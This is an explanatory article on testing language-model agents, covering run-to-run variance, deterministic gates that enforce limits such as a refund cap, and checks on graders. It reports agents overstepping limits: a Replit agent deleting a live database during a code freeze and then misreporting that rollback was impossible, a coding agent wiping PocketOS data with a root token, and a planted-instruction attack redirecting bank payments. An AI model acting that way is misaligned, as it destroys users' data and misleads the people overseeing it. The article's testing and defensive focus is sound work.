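# Testing language-model agents with scripted checks and repeated runs

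## What an agent evaluation measures and where chance enters

A language-model agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools over many steps. It looks up a record or runs a command, reads the result and continues from there. An agent evaluation gives the agent test problems and scores what it does. Developers rely on the scores when they choose a model or approve a release. But the same agent may solve a problem once and fail at it the next time, with nothing changed in between, so part of any score is luck, and only repeated runs can show how often the agent succeeds. Most of the software around the model, by contrast, gives the same result each time. A permission check that refuses a $140 refund today will refuse the identical request tomorrow, so one test of that request is enough.

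### One run from start to score

For example, an online shop might have a refund agent that answers customers' messages. The agent is allowed to refund up to $100 per order, and larger refunds need recorded approval from a human employee.

A *task* is one test problem with a fixed starting state and a success criterion. In one of the shop's tasks, a test database holds an order for a $64 lamp, and the customer writes that the lamp arrived broken. The agent succeeds if the database ends up with exactly one $64 refund against that order. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one task. Some sources call it a trial, including Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

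The *harness* is the software that sets up tasks, starts runs, records them and scores them. It loads the database and passes the customer's message to the agent. The model generates text that the surrounding code parses as a tool call, in this case to look up the order. The code adds the tool's output to the model's input, and the model generates the next step, perhaps a question to the customer. A second language model plays the customer. After a few such rounds, the model generates a request to refund $64.

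That request is first checked by a *gate*, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses an action the agent requests. The gate compares the amount with $100 and, if the amount is larger, looks for an approval record. A request for $64 goes through. If the model had requested $140 with no approval on record, the gate would have refused, and the request would have counted as an *attempt*, which is a forbidden action that the agent requests, whether or not the gate stops it.

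When the conversation ends, the harness holds the *trajectory*, the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results. A *grader* then scores the run. Graders can be code, a model or a person. Here, a few lines of code query the database for the refund, because the agent's closing message is poor evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, where the grader should check whether a reservation exists.

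The same guide has a sample configuration for a refund task in which a grader accepts only refund calls of at most $100. This grader resembles the shop's gate, but a gate can stop a payment, whereas the grader checks the trajectory after the money has moved and can only fail the run.

In an invented example, the shop's team writes 60 tasks and runs each 5 times. Of the 300 runs, 240 succeed, and none contains an attempt at an over-limit refund. From these results, the team can estimate how often the agent does its job and how rarely the model requests a forbidden refund. The results are not evidence that the gate works, because no forbidden request reached it. The 300 runs would have been the same if the gate's limit had been mistakenly set to $1,000.

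### Where the variation comes from

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the sources of variation by layer, and their running example happens to be a customer-support agent too. The innermost layer is token sampling. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. For each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

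p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when raised and more lopsided when lowered. The software then draws a token at random using these probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, four candidate actions have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probability is 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request, so more than one run in three would begin with an action other than the lookup. A temperature of 0.5 raises the lookup's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next draw. Once the code parses the text as a tool call, the tool's reply is added to the input too, so a one-word difference can change what the customer gets.

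Tools also introduce variation, for example when a database row changes or when a service responds too late and the agent's software retries. Test builders can remove some of this variation. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on 23 business applications, restores every application to a saved state before each run and locks the software versions. Each run then starts from the same state, although service response times can still vary during the run.

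A simulated customer adds more random variation because the model playing the customer also samples its words. A model-based grader adds variation too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks, 23 times in full. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4%. In each run, the benchmark's grader writes a new list of criteria for each task and has a model judge the result against it, so two runs of the same task may be judged by different criteria. The 18.9-point spread combines the agent's variation with the grader's, and the two can't be separated using the total scores alone.

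Computing resources can shift a score even when they don't vary from run to run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks throughout. The strictest setting shut down the agent's working environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory or processor allocation, while the loosest had no cap. From the strictest setting to the loosest, the share of runs that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

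Up to three times the recommended resources, errors fell but the success rate stayed within noise, since most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so most of the gain came from agents being able to install large software packages and run tests that need a lot of memory, rather than from fewer crashes. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. If a team keeps every run under the same tight limit, its score will be stable but will underestimate how well the agent performs in a deployment with more resources, and repeating the runs will not reveal this.

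Unannounced model changes have a similar effect. A provider can update a model or its serving software without changing the model's name. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites earlier work that detects a switch to a cheaper or less precise version by comparing outputs that should match. An evaluation that runs for several weeks may span such a change and average the results of two different agents.

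### Why temperature 0 does not remove it

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but on most servers the same input still does not always give the same text. The sampling formula would divide by zero at that temperature, so the software takes the highest-scoring token each time instead, which is called greedy decoding.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from September 2025, traces the cause to the way servers batch requests. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how it divides up its sums. The number of other people using the service at that moment therefore changes the order of the additions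 and, very slightly, the tokens' scores. This usually doesn't affect which token is chosen, but when two are almost tied, the other one can score higher, and every later token then has a different input.

The lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the engineers switched to calculation routines whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical, which shows that the batch-dependent order had caused the differences.

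Deterministic inference is slower. A batch of 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its own version. A team that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own machines can choose to accept the slowdown, but a customer of a hosted model generally doesn't have that choice.

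Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had measured the effect a few months earlier in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They attribute it partly to parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics processor, gave exactly the same numbers. The measurements are valid under either explanation. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of batch size, processor type and processor count, all with greedy decoding. For a small reasoning model that calculated in a common 16-bit format, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics problems had a standard deviation (the typical distance of a result from the average) of 9.15 points. In a 32-bit format it was zero. The larger figure should be read with some care because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than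 3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

Hosted commercial models vary as well. *MemCode* (2026) ran a test of 1,540 questions about long conversations six times with GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, and the overall scores differed by at most 0.84 points, or 13 questions. That range is small, but the task was question answering, with no long chain of tool calls in which a difference could grow. Hydari and Iqbal advise reading "temperature zero" narrowly, to mean only that the software no longer deliberately picks tokens at random. In the invented shop, simulated customers, tool delays and model updates could still cause variation.

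### How far scores move between runs

The largest direct measurement comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub. The agent must change the code to fix each issue, and automated unit tests check whether it succeeded. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one the model's developers recommend. They ran each of the 12 resulting configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

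Most published scores rest on one run per task, so the researchers compared the scores from each of the ten passes through the benchmark. The best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold averaged 31.4%, with single passes ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who tested a change to that agent with one pass before and one after could have reported a 3-point improvement that was due only to chance.

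Setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow the spread. Qwen3-32B's success rate in the second scaffold still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. DeepSWE-preview's average in the first scaffold fell by about a third, from 31.4% to 20.4%, while its standard deviation stayed at 1.0 point.

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared trajectories token by token and found that the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in the first scaffold, the median first difference was at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of temperature-0 runs, on an issue in the Django web framework, the first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the agent then planned to search for a particular class, searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other, it planned to check the source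 code, searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

The Django pair shows how a trivial difference can grow, but not that most early differences matter. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which examined 1,140 trajectories from six models on 19 tasks, found that agents mostly called the same tools in the same order and varied in the details of the calls. Success was significantly linked to variation in the choice and order of tools, but not to variation in the details. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), which put 739 questions to a company's document-search agent ten times each, traced most divergence to the step where the agent plans what to retrieve. Together, these findings suggest that early differences in what an agent chooses to do account for more of the variation in outcomes than early differences in wording.

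*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* tested only open-weight models, and there is less evidence on the strongest closed models. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), in which agents reconstruct circuits from experiments on their pins, ran its 18 tasks twice per model. In the black-box setting, GPT-6 Astra passed 27.8% of the tasks both times and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33.3%. The two scores for the same task differed on average by about 15 points for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Claude Opus 5.5. These single-task differences can't be compared with the spread of a 500-task average, but they make it hard to believe that frontier models no longer have this problem.

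An average score can also vary less between runs than the individual task results behind it. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of models on particle-physics software, repeated its suite five times for ten locally run models. The average scores varied little, with a typical standard deviation of 1.3 points on a 100-point scale, but 49 of the 280 model-task pairs changed between pass and fail at least once.

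### An exact grader does not make a run repeatable

Unit tests graded all 60,000 SWE-bench runs. Unit tests are code and normally give the same result on the same patch every time, so the scores varied because the patches differed.

A team that describes its evaluation as deterministic can easily overlook this. In a deterministic test, everything that affects the result is fixed. For example, the invented shop's engineers can send its gate a request for $100.01 with no approval on record and check that the gate refuses. This test involves no model output, and repeating it adds nothing unless someone has changed the code or its settings. The database query that grades the lamp task is equally exact, but it checks the end of a run that involved sampling. The query always gives the same verdict on the same finished run, but it may give different verdicts on two separate runs.

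*AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 test points and scored the results with a model's judgements and formal verification, which checks whether the agent reached the required final state. Formal verification accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score, because the agent reached the required state in some runs but not in others. Fifteen points passed in all five runs, one failed in all five, and 16 had a mix of passes and failures.

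An exact grader is still worth having because it rules out grader noise as an explanation for a surprising score. But it barely reduces the number of runs needed when the agent is the main source of variation.

### Reading 240 successes out of 300

The term *success rate* can mean either the observed share of runs that succeeded or the probability that a run succeeds. For the invented refund agent, the observed share is 240 out of 300, or 80%. Nobody can observe the probability directly, but the observed share is an estimate of it. Another 300 runs would probably give a slightly different estimate.

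The *standard error* is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in sampling. For 240 successes in 300 independent runs, an observed success rate of 80%, it is about 2.3 percentage points. A *95% interval* extends roughly two standard errors to each side, here from 75.5% to 84.5%. The 95% means that if the team repeated the evaluation many times and computed an interval this way each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true success rate. With one run per task and the same observed rate, the interval would be wider, from about 70% to 90%.

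These figures treat the 300 runs as independent draws, which is not quite right because the five runs of the lamp task, for example, share whatever makes that task easy or hard. The real uncertainty is therefore larger for claims about customers' problems beyond the 60 in the test. How much larger depends on how much the tasks differ from one another.

The interval also covers only what varied by chance during testing. If every run had too little memory, or the provider replaced the model a week later, the true rate in use could lie well outside the interval. Anthropic makes the same point about public leaderboards, where infrastructure effects add uncertainty beyond the ordinary interval. It recommends being sceptical of any lead under 3 points until the two setups are documented and matched.

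## Scripted checks of the limits on an agent

The model never requested an over-limit refund in the 300 runs in the invented shop, so those runs did not test the gate. The team could keep running the agent until the model made such a request, but that might take thousands of runs, and the team could not choose the request. A script can send the gate any request without a model, and the team can work out the correct decision beforehand.

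### An instruction is not a gate

This kind of test works only on limits written in code, not on limits that exist only in the prompt. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. According to SaaStr, the agent's instructions included eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

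Those warnings were part of the model's input, so they could make a deletion less likely but could not block one. The agent had direct access to the production database, and Lemkin's team had not realised that the app used the same database for development and for live data. No code checked or blocked the model's destructive commands before they reached the data. The agent later generated an explanation that it had "panicked" at empty query results. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, since the agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, and he then recovered the data himself.

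Replit's chief executive responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. A short script can test that limit by trying to delete a production row with the agent's credentials and checking that the row is still there. The code freeze was harder to enforce in code. Replit also announced a planning-only mode, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

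### From a sentence in the prompt to code

Suppose the invented shop's prompt includes the rule "Do not refund more than $100 on an order without an employee's approval." The team can turn this rule into a gate by placing a check in front of the tool call that moves the money. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database. The function returns "allow" or "reject", calls no model and changes no data. If it rejects a call, the agent receives a reason instead of the tool's result and can try something else.

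The gate has to read its facts from the shop's records. If it relied on an "approved: yes" field in the model's request, a customer who persuaded the model would also get past the gate. Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Agents with a gate that looked up the booking itself handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without the gate did so in at most 1 of 16.

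Code can enforce many rules this way. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed the policies of three agent benchmarks and judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. For 88 of those, simple measures were enough, such as comparing a tool's arguments with a database record or asking the user to confirm. A language model wrote one of the three policies, so the 74% may not hold for real businesses' rules.

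The other requirements concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation or common sense. A team can sometimes narrow such a rule until code can enforce it. For example, to enforce "Do not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks", code could block the compensation tool until the user replies with exactly the word "compensation". But under this narrower rule, a customer who asked for "some money back" would also be refused.

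When the enforceable rules were only in the prompt, Hong and colleagues found violations in 20% to 78% of tasks. On τ²-bench, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Both models are now old and newer ones may do better, but a better model only makes violations rarer. The team may still want to keep the sentence in the prompt after building the gate, because the agent can then request approval straight away instead of first triggering a refusal.

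A few lines of ordinary code can enforce a refund limit, but they must check more than the form of the request. *LEANGUARD* (2026) points out that a well-formed refund request may still be forbidden because of earlier actions, a missing authorization or a previous attempt at the same operation. For rules that depend on long chains of events, researchers have built dedicated policy languages. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents one called FORGE, whose rules can depend on where a piece of information came from, even if it passed through several agents.

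### A script in place of the model

In a scripted check, a script supplies the tool call that would normally come from the model. It loads a test database with a known order, sets the clock to a fixed time and sends the call through the same entry point as the agent's requests. It then compares the gate's decision with the correct one.

The script should also check the payment records, because a gate can log a refusal even when the payment goes through. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) make the same kind of check at the operating-system level in *guardscope*, a framework for measuring which actions a control checks. They replay fixed actions through a real agent's software without a model, and count a refusal as confirmed only if they find no trace of the refused action in the operating system.

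Their framework also begins each test with a request that the gate must refuse. The remaining actions follow only once the refusal appears in the log. Without this step, a gate that was still starting up could look like one that lets everything through.

The script can make unrealistic requests, because a confused or manipulated model could make them too. It can ask for a refund of a million dollars, put a word in the amount field or cite an approval from someone else's order. The same method works for graders and network isolation, which also have exact correct answers.

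### The refund gate, case by case

The invented shop's rule needs more detail before anyone can test it. The limit applies to the total refunded on an order. An approval covers a single refund on one order and specifies a maximum total and an expiry time. Each request has an ID so that the gate can detect when the agent's software has sent the same request twice. The table shows 14 of the team's 40 scripted checks, all on a $180 order that the customer paid for in dollars.

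| Request | State before the request | Correct decision | A mistake this check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99.99 | Nothing refunded, no approval | Allow | Limit set too low |
| $100.00 | Nothing refunded, no approval | Allow | "Less than $100" in place of "at most $100" |
| $100.01 | Nothing refunded, no approval | Refuse | Limit too high, or cents cut off |
| −$50.00 | Nothing refunded, no approval | Refuse | No check that the amount is positive |
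| £100.00 | Nothing refunded, no approval | Refuse | Number compared without its currency |
| $36.00 | $64.00 refunded, no approval | Allow | Rounding error in the total |
| $36.01 | $64.00 refunded, no approval | Refuse | Limit applied to each refund separately |
| $140.00 | Nothing refunded, no approval | Refuse | Missing approval treated as valid |
| $140.00 | Valid approval for up to $140.00 | Allow | Approvals never read |
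| $140.00 | Same approval, one second after expiry | Refuse | Expiry time ignored |
| $140.00 | Valid approval for a different order | Refuse | Order number not compared |
| $20.00 | $120.00 refunded under an approval for up to $140.00 | Refuse | Approval not marked as used |
| $40.00, with the ID of a paid request | $40.00 refunded by that request | Pay nothing more, return the first result | Retry paid twice |
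| $140.00 | Approval database offline | Refuse | Gate lets requests through when it fails |

Engineers call the method behind the first three rows *boundary-value analysis*. Programming mistakes in a limit tend to show at its edge, so the tester picks values at the limit and just above and below it. If a programmer wrote "less than" instead of "at most", the gate would wrongly refuse $100.00 but handle $99.99 and $100.01 correctly. A test with a $50 refund and a $500 refund would miss this mistake. The same method applies to other limits, such as the cap on the order's running total and the second at which an approval expires.

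The last row depends on a choice by the team. Reddy and colleagues let a call through whenever a gate crashed, so that bugs in the gates would not cause new refusals. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a shop would probably rather delay a refund than pay out an unapproved one. A scripted check will show whether the code lets the call through or blocks it.

Some gates have a third possible decision. *Agentao* (2026), a software framework for running agents, uses "allow", "prompt" and "deny", where "prompt" means asking for confirmation. If the shop's gate worked like this, it would send $100.01 to an employee for confirmation and still deny −$50.00.

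The "allow" rows matter as much as the "refuse" rows, because a gate that refused every refund request would pass all the "refuse" checks. Reddy and colleagues had a milder form of this problem in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where a bug in their gates blocked corrected retries that the tool would have accepted. The shop should also check that a $90 request goes through after the gate has refused one for $140 on the same order.

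### Testing sequences nobody thought of

The table covers only the cases that someone on the team thought of. In *property-based testing*, the team instead writes down a statement that should hold for every input, and a program generates hundreds or thousands of inputs in search of one that breaks it. For the refund gate, the property is that no sequence of calls refunds over $100 on an order without a valid approval. Written out in full:

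*For every sequence of requests and every order: whenever a request pays out, either the total paid on that order is at most $100, or the payment used an approval for that order that had not expired, had not been used before and covered the new total.*

The program generates a random sequence of requests, for instance five on two orders, with random amounts, currencies, IDs and approvals. It sends them to the gate and, after each request, adds up the payments itself. It should take the amounts from the payment records because the gate's running total may be wrong.

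Suppose the gate accepts negative amounts and adds them to its total, while the payment service rejects them. A request for −$50 brings the gate's total to −$50. A request for $150 then brings it to $100, so the gate allows the refund, and the customer receives $150 without approval. A testing tool that finds a failing sequence like this usually tries to simplify it. It could reduce this one to −$0.01 followed by $100.01, which makes the mistake easy to see.

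A gate that refuses everything also satisfies this property, so the team needs a second property requiring the gate to allow any refund from $0.01 to $100.00 on an order with no earlier refunds. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends property-based testing as a starting point for agents as well, because a property can hold across runs whose exact outputs differ. When the test is of a gate, every failure is also repeatable, so the tool only has to save the failing sequence to create another scripted check.

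### Why one execution is enough

A scripted check holds constant everything that affects the gate's decision, so the team needs to repeat it only when the gate's code, its settings or the database software changes. Running all 40 checks after each change takes seconds and costs almost nothing, because no model generates text.

Engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed anything. Huo and colleagues compare agent runs to flaky tests, but some variation is normal in an agent run. In a scripted check, variation means that the test depends on something its author didn't control. For example, the gate may read the real time, so that the approval expires during the test, or an earlier test may have left a refund in the database.

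A flaky result can also reveal a fault in the gate. Suppose two requests for $60 on the same order arrive almost simultaneously. If each reads the order's total before the other has recorded its payment, both read a total of zero and the customer receives $120. This depends on a few milliseconds' difference in timing, so the check fails only occasionally. An engineer who reruns it until it passes hides a fault that can cost the shop money. A better script pauses the first request right after it reads the total, sends the second and then lets the first continue, so that the check fails every time if the gate has this fault.

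In a third case, the gate itself contains a model. *ActGov* (2026) describes a gate in which fixed rules make the decision, but a language model first extracts some of the facts, such as where an argument in the request came from. A script can test the rules exactly by supplying those facts. The extraction involves sampling, so the team has to estimate its error rate from repeated runs.

### What a pass proves

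When the check for $100.01 passes, the team knows that the gate refuses this request in this state. This holds however often the model makes the request, and it would hold with a different model. The team can learn how often the model makes such requests only by running the agent. For inputs that no check covers, a pass is indirect evidence, and its strength depends on how well the team chose the boundaries and properties to check.

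A passing check does not show that the rule is right. The shop's gate compares refunds with $100 but not with the price of the order, so it would allow a $90 refund on the $64 lamp. All 40 checks could still pass, because the people who wrote them worked from the same incomplete rule.

Reddy and colleagues checked each of their gates' refusals against the benchmark's reference solution. All 161 refusals by a gate for cancellations were correct, but only 2 of the 42 by a gate for baggage changes were. Both gates were deterministic, so the baggage gate's errors were repeatable.

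Rules that a model has translated from a written policy need particular care. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a preprint from a company that built a tool for such translations, reports that 37% of the candidate rules for τ²-bench's airline tasks and 13% for its retail tasks had to be repaired or rejected because of structural defects. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action, but the translated rule blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it.

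Another rule looked sound but refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs that had completed their tasks. Yu and colleagues found the problem by replaying recorded runs through the rules without calling a model. The invented shop could do the same with its 240 successful runs. Each contains only actions that led to a correct result, so if a new gate refuses one of those actions, someone should recheck its rule.

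A pass also doesn't rule out other ways for the agent to cause the same effect. Toyoda and colleagues make the general point that a control can evaluate only the actions that reach it. If the shop's agent can also issue gift cards, a customer could receive $500 in gift cards without any request reaching the refund gate. The team should therefore list every tool and credential that can move money and write checks for each.

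In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task and used a root API token, a key with full rights. A gate on the agent's ordinary database tool would not have stopped the deletion if the token bypassed it. Replit's current design also has a second route to production, because the agent can delete a column in the development database and publishing the app then deletes it in production. Replit's software flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this route needs its own scripted check.

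Finally, passing such a check is little evidence that the agent is useful. In one airline task, the agent repeatedly tried a forbidden action. Reddy and colleagues' gate blocked it each time, but the agent never found a permitted way to solve the customer's problem and failed all five runs.

### The objection that this is only plumbing

One might object that these tests cover only a simple comparison of a number with 100, when people want to know whether the agent's judgement is good. The gate can't check whether a lamp really arrived broken, so an agent that believes every customer could give away $100 on every order without exceeding the limit.

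Scripted checks cannot replace runs of the agent. In a simulated bank described by Yu and colleagues, planted instructions were meant to redirect payments. Their gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent the planted payment to someone the account holder had paid before, which the bank's policy allowed.

The code and permissions around the model determine how much damage a bad judgement can do. The model that Lemkin used made a serious mistake, which destroyed live data because the agent could write to the live database. A team that tests only the model's judgement learns how often such mistakes occur, but not whether anything will stop them. Tests of the limits on an agent seem to be rare. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests concerned security, policy compliance, performance or similar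 requirements.

The checks are simple, which is also a reason to do them first. In an afternoon, a team can rule out an over-limit refund through the refund tool, within what the checks cover. No number of successful runs can do that. The team can then use runs, which cost more, for questions that code cannot settle.

### Why the results must stay apart

Combining scripted checks and repeated runs into a single score can hide a broken limit. Suppose the invented shop has 40 checks and 300 runs. If every check passes and 240 runs succeed, the combined score is 280 out of 340, or 82.4%. If a programmer then breaks the expiry rule, so that the gate accepts approvals from last year, one check fails and the score drops only to 279 out of 340, or 82.1%.

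The broken limit lowered the score by 0.3 points. The standard error of the success rate from the 300 runs was about 2.3 points, so anyone who saw the drop would reasonably put it down to chance. If one more run had succeeded, the score would have been back at 82.4%. With three more successes it would have been 82.9%, and the shop would have recorded an improvement despite the broken gate.

The pooled score also depends on how many checks the team writes. With 340 passing checks instead of 40, the same agent would score 580 out of 640, or 90.6%. This score has no clear meaning because its two parts measure different things. The 300 runs are a sample, but the engineers chose the 40 checks deliberately, so passing 39 of them does not mean that the gate handles 97.5% of requests correctly. A gate that ignores expiry times, for example, will accept every expired approval.

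In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% can still have an excellent average. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead. Their safety measure is an estimate, based on a model's judgment of agent runs. The case for keeping safety separate is even stronger when the result is exact, as it is with a scripted check.

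Anthropic recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% for regression suites, which repeat tasks that an agent could already do. That target allows for an occasional chance failure, but scripted checks don't fail by chance, so the shop should require all 40 to pass. It should report them on their own line, next to the 80% success rate and its interval. If one fails, the report should name the fault, because "the gate accepts expired approvals" is far more useful than "39 out of 40" to whoever decides on the release.

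## Checking the graders before trusting the scores

The invented shop's 80% success rate is the share of runs that its graders passed. If a grader fails correct refunds or passes wrong ones, the rate is inaccurate, and the standard error of 2.3 points does not account for grading mistakes. The team can find many such faults before running the agent by using the same kind of script that tested the gate.

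### How code, models and people misjudge a run

Anthropic recommends code graders wherever possible because they are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to fail when a correct answer takes a form the programmer did not expect. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. One check expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong. Some tasks were also ambiguous, and others had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive scaffold, and the scaffold may account for part of the gain.

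Grading code can also be too lenient. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give an example from SWE-bench, where an agent had to fix how a plotting library handles missing data. The unit test removed x and y values only from the same rows, so one agent's patch passed even though it stops with an error when more x values than y values are missing.

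A model grader compares the result with written criteria, so it can accept 96.12, but it can also accept a wrong answer that looks plausible. One question in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, is how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the model grader passed it.

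Model graders can also be inconsistent. MCP-Atlas uses one model grader for all its tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that when this grader was given identical input twice at temperature 0, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. The grader's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40.

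Human graders are usually used to check the other two kinds of grader, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Anthropic judges a task by whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If they don't, the task's wording may be the cause.

### Why more runs do not help

Repeating runs averages out luck, but it doesn't correct a grading error that occurs every time. Suppose that in 3 of the shop's 60 tasks, the grader looks for the text "64" while the database stores "64.00", so it rejects every correct refund. If the agent always solves these tasks, the measured success rate is 5 points too low. With 30,000 runs instead of 300, the standard error would shrink from 2.3 points to about 0.2, but the rate would still be 5 points too low.

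A code grader's mistake is easy to undo once someone finds it. If the harness saved each run's final database, the team can correct the query and regrade all 300 runs without rerunning the agent.

### Four checks for a grader

To test a grader, a script gives it finished results whose correct verdicts the team already knows. Zhang and colleagues use four kinds. A reference solution, which is a known correct result, must pass. A run in which the agent did nothing must fail. A *near-miss*, which is wrong in one detail, must fail as well, and a correct result that differs harmlessly from the reference must pass. For the invented lamp task, the checks could look like this:

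| Result given to the grader | Correct verdict | A mistake this check catches |
|---|---|---|
| One $64 refund on the lamp order | Pass | Impossible task or wrongly configured grader |
| No refund | Fail | Credit for doing nothing |
| One $46 refund on the lamp order | Fail | Amount not compared |
| One $64 refund on the customer's other order | Fail | Order number not compared |
| Two $64 refunds on the lamp order | Fail | Search stops at the first match |
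| One $64 refund on the lamp order, after two lookups instead of one | Pass | Grader demands a fixed sequence of steps |

If a task comes with a reference solution, a program can generate most of the other results from it. Zhang and colleagues created near-misses by removing one step or slightly changing one argument, and harmless variants by adding, for example, a call that only reads data. They also tested the checks by deleting one comparison from the grader and seeing whether any verdict became wrong. If the shop's team deleted the comparison of order numbers and every verdict was still right, it would know it had forgotten the fourth row.

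They applied this to 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. For 89 tasks, the grader gave the right verdict every time. For 33, it rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it caught 53% of a task's near-misses. For the other 24, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, and the grader gave full marks to an agent that did nothing on 23 of them.

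The same fault was already in the original τ-bench. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades a run by comparing the final database with the correct one. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. Repeated runs don't change the do-nothing agent's score, even if a task counts only when every run succeeds.

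The shop would have this problem in any task where a customer wants a $140 refund without approval and the correct outcome is no refund. An agent that never answered would pass these tasks, so it would score 10% if 6 of the 60 tasks were like this. The grader should also require something that only a working agent produces, such as a request for approval in the shop's records.

Model graders need these checks too, but the team should repeat each check because the verdict can vary. On MCP-Atlas, even when the grader was given the reference claims word for word, it accepted all of them on only 475 of 500 tasks.

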